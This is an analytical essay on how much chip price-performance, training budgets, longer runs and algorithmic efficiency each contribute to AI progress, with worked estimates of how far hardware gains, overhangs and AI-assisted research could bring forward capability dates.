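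Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each year, a dollar of training therefore bought about 1.43 times as many operations as the year before (5 / 3.5). That is close to the 1.49-fold yearly growth in chip price-performance since 2023, and not far from the longer-term rate of 1.32-fold. The match is only approximate because the series cover different years and training costs include electricity and networking as well as chips.

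Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance accounts for log(1.43) / log(5), or 22%, of the growth in training compute.

Part of the 3.5-fold growth in cost comes from longer training, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. If longer runs explain a third of the growth in compute, as in the analysis that Grunewald and Phenicie cite, they contribute a factor of 1.7 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.05 would then come from spending on more chips at once. The last column of the table adds a factor of 6 for algorithms, an estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025).

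| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of training compute | Share of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for chips running at once | 2.05 | 45% | 21% |
| Longer training | 1.7 | 33% | 16% |
| Better price-performance | 1.43 | 22% | 10% |
| Algorithms | 6 | – | 53% |
| All together | – | 5-fold | 30-fold |

Over six years at these rates, training compute would grow about 15,600-fold, because spending would grow about 1,840-fold and each dollar would buy 8.5 times as much compute.

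Longer training runs can't keep contributing at this rate for long. If run length grew 1.7-fold a year from three months, it would reach almost nine months after two years and 15 months after three. By then, a developer might do better to wait for the next generation of chips before starting.

### Kaplan's account

Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale." In contrast, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

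The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. It also fits an earlier note from Anthropic, which Willison (2025) published on a blog. Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

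OpenAI trained GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2020, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since then, so a frontier model on that trend would now take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used about a thirtieth of that.

If the whole frontier had fallen behind the trend without outsiders noticing, the growth rate would need correcting. The table assumes that chip price-performance improved at the same rate in every case, so the correction changes only the budget figures.

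| Frontier training compute after six years | Growth per year | Price-performance's share of that growth |
|---|---|---|
| On Epoch AI's trend | 5.0-fold | 22% |
| 10 times below it | 3.4-fold | 29% |
| 30 times below it | 2.8-fold | 34% |

The last row is probably too extreme. Epoch AI follows the five largest models from any developer, while Kaplan describes most of the models from one. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The 5-fold trend may well be somewhat too high, but no one can say by how much until other companies publish their figures.

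### Estimating progress from benchmarks

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much capabilities have improved, subtract what extra computation would explain, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that extra inputs don't explain.

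Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 6-fold a year comes from a calculation of this kind. They first combine results from many benchmarks to put models on a common scale, since models released years apart have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. On average, frontier models improve each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, the next step combines this trend with data on training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from computation and how much from better software. In the simplest case, if a new model matches last year's best with a sixth of the operations, efficiency has grown 6-fold.

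Errors in the compute data therefore affect the result directly. Suppose effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as in the first table, but training compute grows only 3.4-fold. Algorithms must then contribute nearly 9-fold a year rather than 6-fold. Their share of the total rises from 53% to 64%, while the share of chip price-performance stays at about 10%. Kaplan's disclosure mainly shifts credit from budgets to algorithms.

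### Falling prices

A second method tracks the cost of running a model that can reach a fixed score. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a great deal between tests. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Estimates from earlier studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one set of competition math problems to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance.

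Only part of a price drop comes from better algorithms in the model. A developer may have found a way to get the same score from a smaller model, but the provider may also have bought newer chips, installed better serving software, or accepted a lower profit. A provider that charges twice its costs and then halves its markup lowers its price by 25% with no change in technology. The price providers pay for chips also includes NVIDIA's profit margin.

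Hardware's share of the 13-fold fall depends on the measure of hardware progress. Peak price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, which accounts for 16% of the fall on a logarithmic scale. But in SemiAnalysis' comparison, a token cost about a tenth as much on the GB300 as on the H200 at a medium speed. If providers switched from the H200 to the GB300 over two years, the switch contributed about 3.2-fold a year, or 45% of the fall. Some of that gain came from software written for the newer chips.

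Hardware probably matters more for the cost of using AI than for the cost of training it. Falling prices are also weak evidence about the cost of reaching a new capability, because developers can train a small, cheap model on a large model's answers. This quickly lowers the price of a capability that already exists, but someone must first pay to train the large model.

### Pretraining loss

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss, as log-perplexity, for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

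GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the scores, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from the amounts of computation and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

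The acceleration alone doesn't show how fast algorithms improved, because better methods and more computation both lower the loss. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to AI doing some of the research. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems in 2026 and used the research and larger supply of chips that had built up in the meantime.

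That explanation fits the earlier data well. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, so the sevenfold acceleration looks partly like a company catching up after a stall. (The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. One candidate is a change in how the models divide text into tokens, though thezvi doubts that an artifact explains the curve.)

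Capabilities improved a lot even while the loss stood still. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

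GPT-4.5 was a larger model with better pretraining, and it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but were trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in long chains of reasoning. They scored 15.5 and 22 points more than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal pretraining losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

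These results support Kaplan's view that methods mattered more than the size of the pretraining run. So does Epoch AI's own index, where the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But reasoning still needs hardware, because reinforcement learning takes additional computation and a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering is much more expensive to run. Cheaper inference helped make reasoning practical.

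### Algorithms that need large scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every size of training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain one innovation at a time.

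Researchers changed single components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer that adjusts the weights or the method of encoding word order, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced computation by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped: the individual tests implied that one set of improvements would cut computation 21.7-fold compared with an older network, but together they cut it only 7.9-fold. Even with innovations from other studies included, the total reduction at small scale was less than 100-fold.

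Much of the missing progress seems to have come from methods whose advantage grows with computation. To describe these, Gundlach and colleagues replace the single efficiency factor with a function f(C), defined so that a new method using C / f(C) operations performs as well as an old method using C. The new method helps equally at every scale if f(C) is constant, but helps larger developers more if f(C) rises with C.

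The clearest case is the change from LSTMs, the standard language networks before 2017, to transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. A transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size.

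Another gain came from a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations differ little for small models, but the gap widens as models grow.

At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over LSTMs. The switch to transformers contributed 352-fold and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold, together making up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of what looked like steady invention came from a few ideas whose benefits increased each year because training runs kept growing.

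The choice of baseline can even determine whether a measurement shows any progress. The transformer becomes more efficient every year relative to an LSTM as computation grows, but the same design shows no progress when the baseline is a 2017 transformer.

However, the study extrapolates a very long way. The largest network in its experiments had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3 70B has over 2,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also can't be sure which recipe developers used for many historical models, and the study covers only pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared. The evidence that scale matters to algorithmic progress is strong, but the exact shares could be far off.

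### Can hardware and algorithms be separated?

If some algorithms work only with enough computation, there is no unique way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. The table applies both formulas to invented numbers.

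| | A | T | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| More compute only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the usual model, algorithms and compute each contribute a factor of ten. Under the alternative, their contributions depend on which improves first. If algorithms improve first, there is no gain until compute grows, and compute seems to deliver the whole 100-fold gain. If compute grows first, each contributes a factor of ten.

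If growing compute had caused every algorithmic gain, better price-performance would account for 22% of the growth in effective compute, the same as its share of the growth in training compute, instead of 10%. This is a rough upper limit for the role of better chips. If training compute grew only 3.4-fold a year, the limit would be 29%.

The true figure is probably well below that limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large scale precisely because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found more methods that work at a fixed size. The bias also shrinks when the measurement covers a shorter period, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows with invented numbers:

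- A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶, so the algorithms seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient.
- The company then trains a smaller model using the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that one with 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, so at constant compute the gain is 2.5-fold.

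In this example, the growth in compute raises a yearly estimate by about a third. It could raise the 22,000-fold estimate, which covers 11 years, by far more. No AI company has published the comparison needed to measure this effect.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware, comes close to measuring software progress alone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. That is much faster than the progress Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. But they counted operations, while the contest measures time, so entrants also gain by keeping the GPUs busier. Entrants can also tune everything for one small model, and many of their tricks may not carry over to a large one.

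The work of keeping GPUs busy also makes it harder to tell how much of AI companies' progress came from hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that faster chips and larger clusters are harder to use fully. Suppose engineers work all year to keep a new, larger cluster running at 40% of its peak, the same as the old one. An outside observer would record a large growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though much of the new hardware would have sat idle without the engineers' work. The LineShine team did this kind of work when it achieved a tenfold speedup on unchanged processors.

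Part of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes from hardware. An LSTM has to process a text one token at a time, while a transformer can train on all the tokens at once, which suits a GPU's thousands of threads. Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave out this speed advantage because they count operations, not the time a chip takes to do them.

### Experiments need chips too

Better algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers run experiments to find them. Two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and usually the only way to find that out is to train a model. Results from small models can mislead when a method's value changes with scale, so some experiments have to use large models. Kaplan credits algorithms with most recent progress but still calls compute "perhaps the most important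 resource" for AI research.

Training its finished models may take only a small part of Anthropic's computing. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 8,000 years at 40% of peak speed. If an H100 costs $28,000 and lasts four years, the run uses $56 million worth of chips, or perhaps $110 million with power, networking and buildings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Ten such runs would cost less than 3% of that annual figure. Serving customers takes up much of the remainder, but even a small part of it would pay for many experiments.

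Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow the search for better algorithms. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that a lack of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra research labor, but still considers it plausible that compute will become the limit later. The evidence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so its researchers had far more chips for experiments as well as better AI to help them.

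## How far a hardware gain brings forward a capability date

On current trends, a sudden tenfold gain across all AI hardware would bring a given AI capability forward by about eight months, and a doubling would bring it forward by less than three. These shifts are small because effective compute already grows about 30-fold a year, so developers would soon reach the same level without the gain. None of the CPU advances, from SLIDE to LineShine, comes close to doubling total effective compute.

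### The seven cases compared

| Case | What became faster | By how much | Share of AI work affected | Once or yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Peak arithmetic per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | Nearly all training, most inference | Yearly, in spurts |
| SLIDE | Training shallow networks on a CPU | About 10 times, against ordinary software on the same CPU | Very little | Once |
| Matrix units in CPUs | Dense multiplication on a CPU | Up to 4.5 times | The small part that CPUs do | Once, unless designers keep adding multipliers |
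| LineShine | Training on a CPU-only supercomputer | 10.3 times, from better software | About 0.025% of the capacity at the largest known AI sites | Once |
| CPU inference | Serving with CPUs beside data-center GPUs | 12–24% more requests | Serving when caches overflow GPU memory | Once |
| Agents' CPU work | Training steps on coding tasks | 1.4 times, from better scheduling | Reinforcement learning with sandboxes | Once |
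| Frontier training overall | Effective compute | 30-fold a year, including 6-fold from algorithms | All frontier training | Yearly |

Of the hardware cases, only accelerators cover most AI work and improve every year. Growth of 49% a year compounds to a factor of 7.3 over five years. This is less than SLIDE's tenfold gain on its own task, but it applies to nearly everything AI companies run.

### A one-time gain

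Suppose effective compute stands at E today and grows by a factor G each year. A capability arrives when effective compute reaches some level E\*, which takes

t = ln(E\* / E) / ln G years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a hardware gain multiplies effective compute by k today, developers start from kE instead of E. The wait becomes ln(E\* / kE) / ln G, which is shorter by

Δt = ln k / ln G years

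At a steady rate of progress, the time a hardware gain saves doesn't depend on how far away the capability is. Similarly, a walker with a 10-kilometer head start who walks at 5 kilometers an hour arrives two hours early, however long the walk.

The main uncertainty in G is the pace of algorithmic progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table combines three values from that range with 5-fold yearly growth in training compute.

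| Algorithmic progress | G | Time saved by a doubling | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15 | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 6-fold a year | 30 | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 60-fold a year | 300 | 1.5 months | 4.8 months |

The faster everything else improves, the less time a given hardware gain saves. The trend already includes ordinary progress in chips, so only a gain beyond the trend brings the date forward. If NVIDIA's next generation arrives on schedule with the usual improvement, k is 1 and the forecast doesn't change.

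Two other measurements allow a rough check that doesn't require assuming a value of G. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that with fixed algorithms the time horizon grows with training compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, and at that rate the same growth takes between ten and eleven months.

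The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a longer time saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the effect of a tenfold increase in compute at about 15 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so those 15 points equal about 13 months of progress. That figure may be too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. Still, the eight-month estimate could be too low.

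### A lasting change in the rate

A faster rate of improvement works differently from a single jump. If a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, it is four orders of magnitude (OOMs) away. When effective compute grows 30-fold a year (G = 30), it gains 1.48 OOMs a year, of which better chips contribute 0.17.

| Scenario | Growth, OOMs a year | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 1.48 | 2.7 |
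| Chip price-performance improves twice as fast | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| Chips stop improving | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| Training budgets stop growing | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| Only chips improve | 0.17 | 23 |

Doubling the pace of chip progress brings the capability date forward by a little over three months. It shortens the wait for any target by about 10%, so it saves more time on distant capabilities than on near ones. If chips stopped improving but companies kept raising their budgets at the same rate, the date would slip by only about four months.

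In the last row, budgets and algorithms are frozen and only hardware improves. A developer would then have to wait about 23 years for the same money to buy 10,000 times as much computation. The wait would be 30 years if chips improved by 36% a year and 18 years if they improved by 66%, the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval.

### The CPU cases in days

If CPUs do a fraction s of AI arithmetic and become m times as fast, while the accelerators stay the same, total capacity changes from 1 to (1 − s) + sm. The gain is therefore

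k = 1 + s(m − 1)

The CPUs and the accelerators do separate work and their output adds up, so Amdahl's law doesn't apply here. The coding-training row below uses it because each training step waits for the sandboxes.

No one publishes the share of AI arithmetic that CPUs do, so the inputs in the second column are assumptions, mostly generous ones.

| Case | Assumed inputs | k | Time saved at G = 30 |
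|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs become 16 times as fast | CPUs do 1% of AI arithmetic | 1.15 | 15 days |
| CPUs become 4.5 times as fast | CPUs do 1% of AI arithmetic | 1.035 | 4 days |
| A SLIDE-like shortcut | Every model skips an output layer with 7% of its arithmetic, at no cost | 1.075 | 8 days |
| CPUs help run models | CPUs add 5% to every GPU server's memory speed, and nothing else limits AI work | 1.05 | 5 days |
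| Better CPU scheduling for coding agents | Such training takes half of all training time and becomes 1.4 times as fast | 1.17 | 17 days |
| LineShine joins the largest AI sites | Those sites' chips all run at 40% of peak | 1.00025 | 40 minutes |

If G is 15, the saving in the first row rises from 15 days to 19. The second row is more realistic because it is based on measurements of AMX, while the first row's factor of 16 is ACE's density, not its speed. The assumption that CPUs do 1% of the arithmetic matters more. If they did 10%, a 16-fold speedup would save about three months, but nothing suggests that their share is that high.

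### Does capability follow effective compute?

The formula assumes that a model's capability depends almost entirely on effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude.

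After Whitfill and colleagues allowed for differences between model families and benchmarks, one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. That rose to 95% when they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, the sample included only two model families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

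In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, predicted that another 100-fold increase in scale alone would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, and that 2026 would begin a new "age of research." By the formula, a 100-fold gain is worth 16 months of progress at the current pace. Progress has been very fast since that interview, but Kaplan credits most recent gains to algorithms, which fits Sutskever's emphasis on research. It also means that a faster chip may not substitute for those gains as directly as multiplying the two factors implies.

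AI progress also depends on data, which spending on chips doesn't directly buy. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes a study he did with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. Both take computation, so faster chips would help with data too, though someone still has to invent the methods.

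### When the extra compute becomes usable

The formula also assumes that the whole gain arrives today. But a better chip improves only the machines that contain it, and companies keep using their old ones. Suppose a new chip gives twice the expected performance for the same money, and the world's total AI capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for quarterly sales.

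- After one year, companies would have the old capacity of 1 plus new capacity of 3 instead of 1.5. The total of 4 is 1.6 times the expected 2.5.
- After two years, the total would be 11.5 instead of 6.25, or 1.84 times as much.

A capability due in a year would then come about 1.7 months early instead of 2.4. Rapid growth limits the delay because most of the chips in use are always new. The delay would be much longer in a slower-growing industry.

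Better performance per dollar also does little for a company that has no more electricity available, unless performance per watt improves too. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that OpenAI began the year with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would end the year with more than 5. By this estimate, their total compute grew three- to fourfold. If the share used for training stays constant, that is somewhat below the 5-fold yearly growth used to estimate G.

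CPUs are scarce in 2026, and agents need them to run commands, but the calculation for CPUs assumes they would otherwise be idle. At Xiaomi's ratio of ten cores per GPU, a 60-core CPU can run the sandboxes for six GPUs. Using it for matrix multiplication instead would add about a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic throughput and might leave several GPUs waiting. The true k for moving busy CPUs to AI arithmetic could easily be below 1.

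### The hardware overhang argument

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power far larger than a new kind of AI needs. The argument is that if the decisive algorithm comes late, chips will be so plentiful that developers can run huge numbers of copies of the new system from the first day. In that case, more hardware would make the change more abrupt, but not necessarily earlier.

A company that can train a capable model can also run a great many copies of it. Running a model takes only a third as many operations per token as training it. The cluster of 8,960 TPUs that could train Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens in 44 days could therefore process about 12 million tokens a second with the finished model, if arithmetic were the only limit. Even at a tenth of that rate, to allow for slow memory, it could run about 24,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second.

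In 2026, AI companies are short of nearly every kind of chip, so they are less likely to have a large idle stock that a new algorithm could put to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers choose methods to fit their hardware. If they do, it is also unlikely that researchers will know how to build superintelligence but lack the hardware to run it.

An overhang could also build up if developers paused. Suppose they stopped training larger models and improving algorithms for two years, while chip makers kept improving their chips. If the computation a fixed budget buys kept growing 49% a year, it would be 2.2 times as large by the end of the pause, enough to make up just under three of the 24 months lost. If companies also kept buying chips and the compute available for training grew 5-fold a year, developers would have 25 times as much and could make up about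 11 months. Most of that overhang would come from stockpiling chips, which is easier to observe and restrict than engineering progress.

### Faster experiments and better chips

So far the calculations have treated algorithmic progress as independent of hardware. But faster chips also let researchers run more experiments. Whitfill and colleagues model the strongest form of this link, with two equations:

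time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the field advances, and λ describes how much more progress extra experiments bring. The number of researchers doesn't appear. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so all progress then depends on compute.

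In such a world, a company that suddenly had k times as much compute for both training and experiments would eventually be as far ahead as if it had jumped forward along the compute trend. With compute growing 5-fold a year,

Δt = ln k / ln 5

A twofold hardware gain would save 5.2 months and a tenfold gain about 17 months, roughly twice as much as before. Part of the saving would come late, because the extra experiments would take time to improve algorithms. Doubling the pace of chip progress would also save more, about six months of the 2.7 years instead of three months. If budgets were frozen but researchers kept working, better chips could deliver the 10,000-fold gain in about 11 years instead of 23.

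AI can also speed up research by doing some of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which is about 1 if both have tripled each year;
- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 6.5.

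If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff. For that to happen, one more index point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but predicts that the productivity gain per point will keep growing.

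At 9% per point, the loop adds further algorithmic progress equal to about 56% of any gain, then another 56% of that addition, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, the total effect is 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + ..., or about 2.3 times the original gain. A tenfold hardware gain would eventually bring a capability date forward by about 19 months instead of eight.

This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The 15% threshold assumes they improve 3-fold a year. If they improve 6-fold a year, as G = 30 assumes, and the growth of research effort doesn't change, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimate of the current strength. So the evidence can't rule out that AI research is already near the point where acceleration sustains itself. Near that point, a small hardware gain could have a large effect, and a formula with a constant G stops being useful.

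Actual gains from AI-written improvements can be modest. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the time to train language models by 1%. By the formula, that one improvement brings a capability date forward by about a day. It would take many such discoveries each week to change the trend much.

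Using AI to design better chips for AI would create a slower feedback loop, because designers have to test a new chip, manufacturers have to produce it and data centers have to install it. LineShine's hardware development began in 2023, and the machine entered the TOP500 in 2026. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an interview with the research organization's James Tillman and Tom Davidson, makes the related point that an acceleration based on software alone would be faster, and harder to govern, than one that needed new chips and factories. Even if AI doubled the pace of chip progress, the wait for a capability would shrink by only about 10%, unless faster experiments shortened it further.

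### If compute grows more slowly

Slower growth in compute would delay a capability date. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. To explore the effect of a slowdown, they used OpenAI's planned spending on compute, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that chips would keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate.

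If the old trend continued, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability by 2029. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, extrapolated to a similar date, 4.8 years after the release of o1. Under OpenAI's planned spending, progress slows and the date moves to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown begins.

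The model leaves out researchers, whose numbers could keep growing while compute growth slows. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. If the flattening at the top of their Llama and Qwen data is real, each further increase in compute helps less, and the delay in reaching week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

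The dates are probably too late, since the forecast predates the faster progress of 2026. The model also assumes that AI researchers cannot make up for missing chips. In METR's original study, the expected effect is milder because investment in algorithms partly makes up for limits on compute. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests a larger effect, since a shortage of energy or chips could also slow algorithmic progress if most algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

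Better chips matter much more if growth in compute spending slows. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months. If the company's spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, both would double every 1.7 years. If chips improved twice as fast as they do now, both would double about every ten months, close to the old rate.

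### Can more researchers replace chips?

Whether AI could keep improving quickly on a fixed supply of chips depends largely on how well research labor can replace computation. Whitfill and Wu describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, careful thinking can replace experiments, for example through better designs and smaller trial runs. If it is below 1, researchers eventually run out of useful work unless they get more chips. At 0, ten times as many researchers achieve no more unless they can also run more experiments.

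The table applies their formula to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, giving labor and compute equal weight.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labor can more than double research effort on the same chips. But doubling the compute would then nearly double research effort again. So if a lack of compute would prevent a software-only explosion, hardware progress matters more, because chips would limit how fast research could go.

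Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which means labor and compute substitute easily. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, they got σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

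The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took 10% of research and development compute and experiments took 90%, though the definitions may differ. The one-third assumption matters most for the second estimate, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance.

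A more recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two ways in which better technology adds AI research labor. Efficiency provides more labor per chip, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments stops the process.

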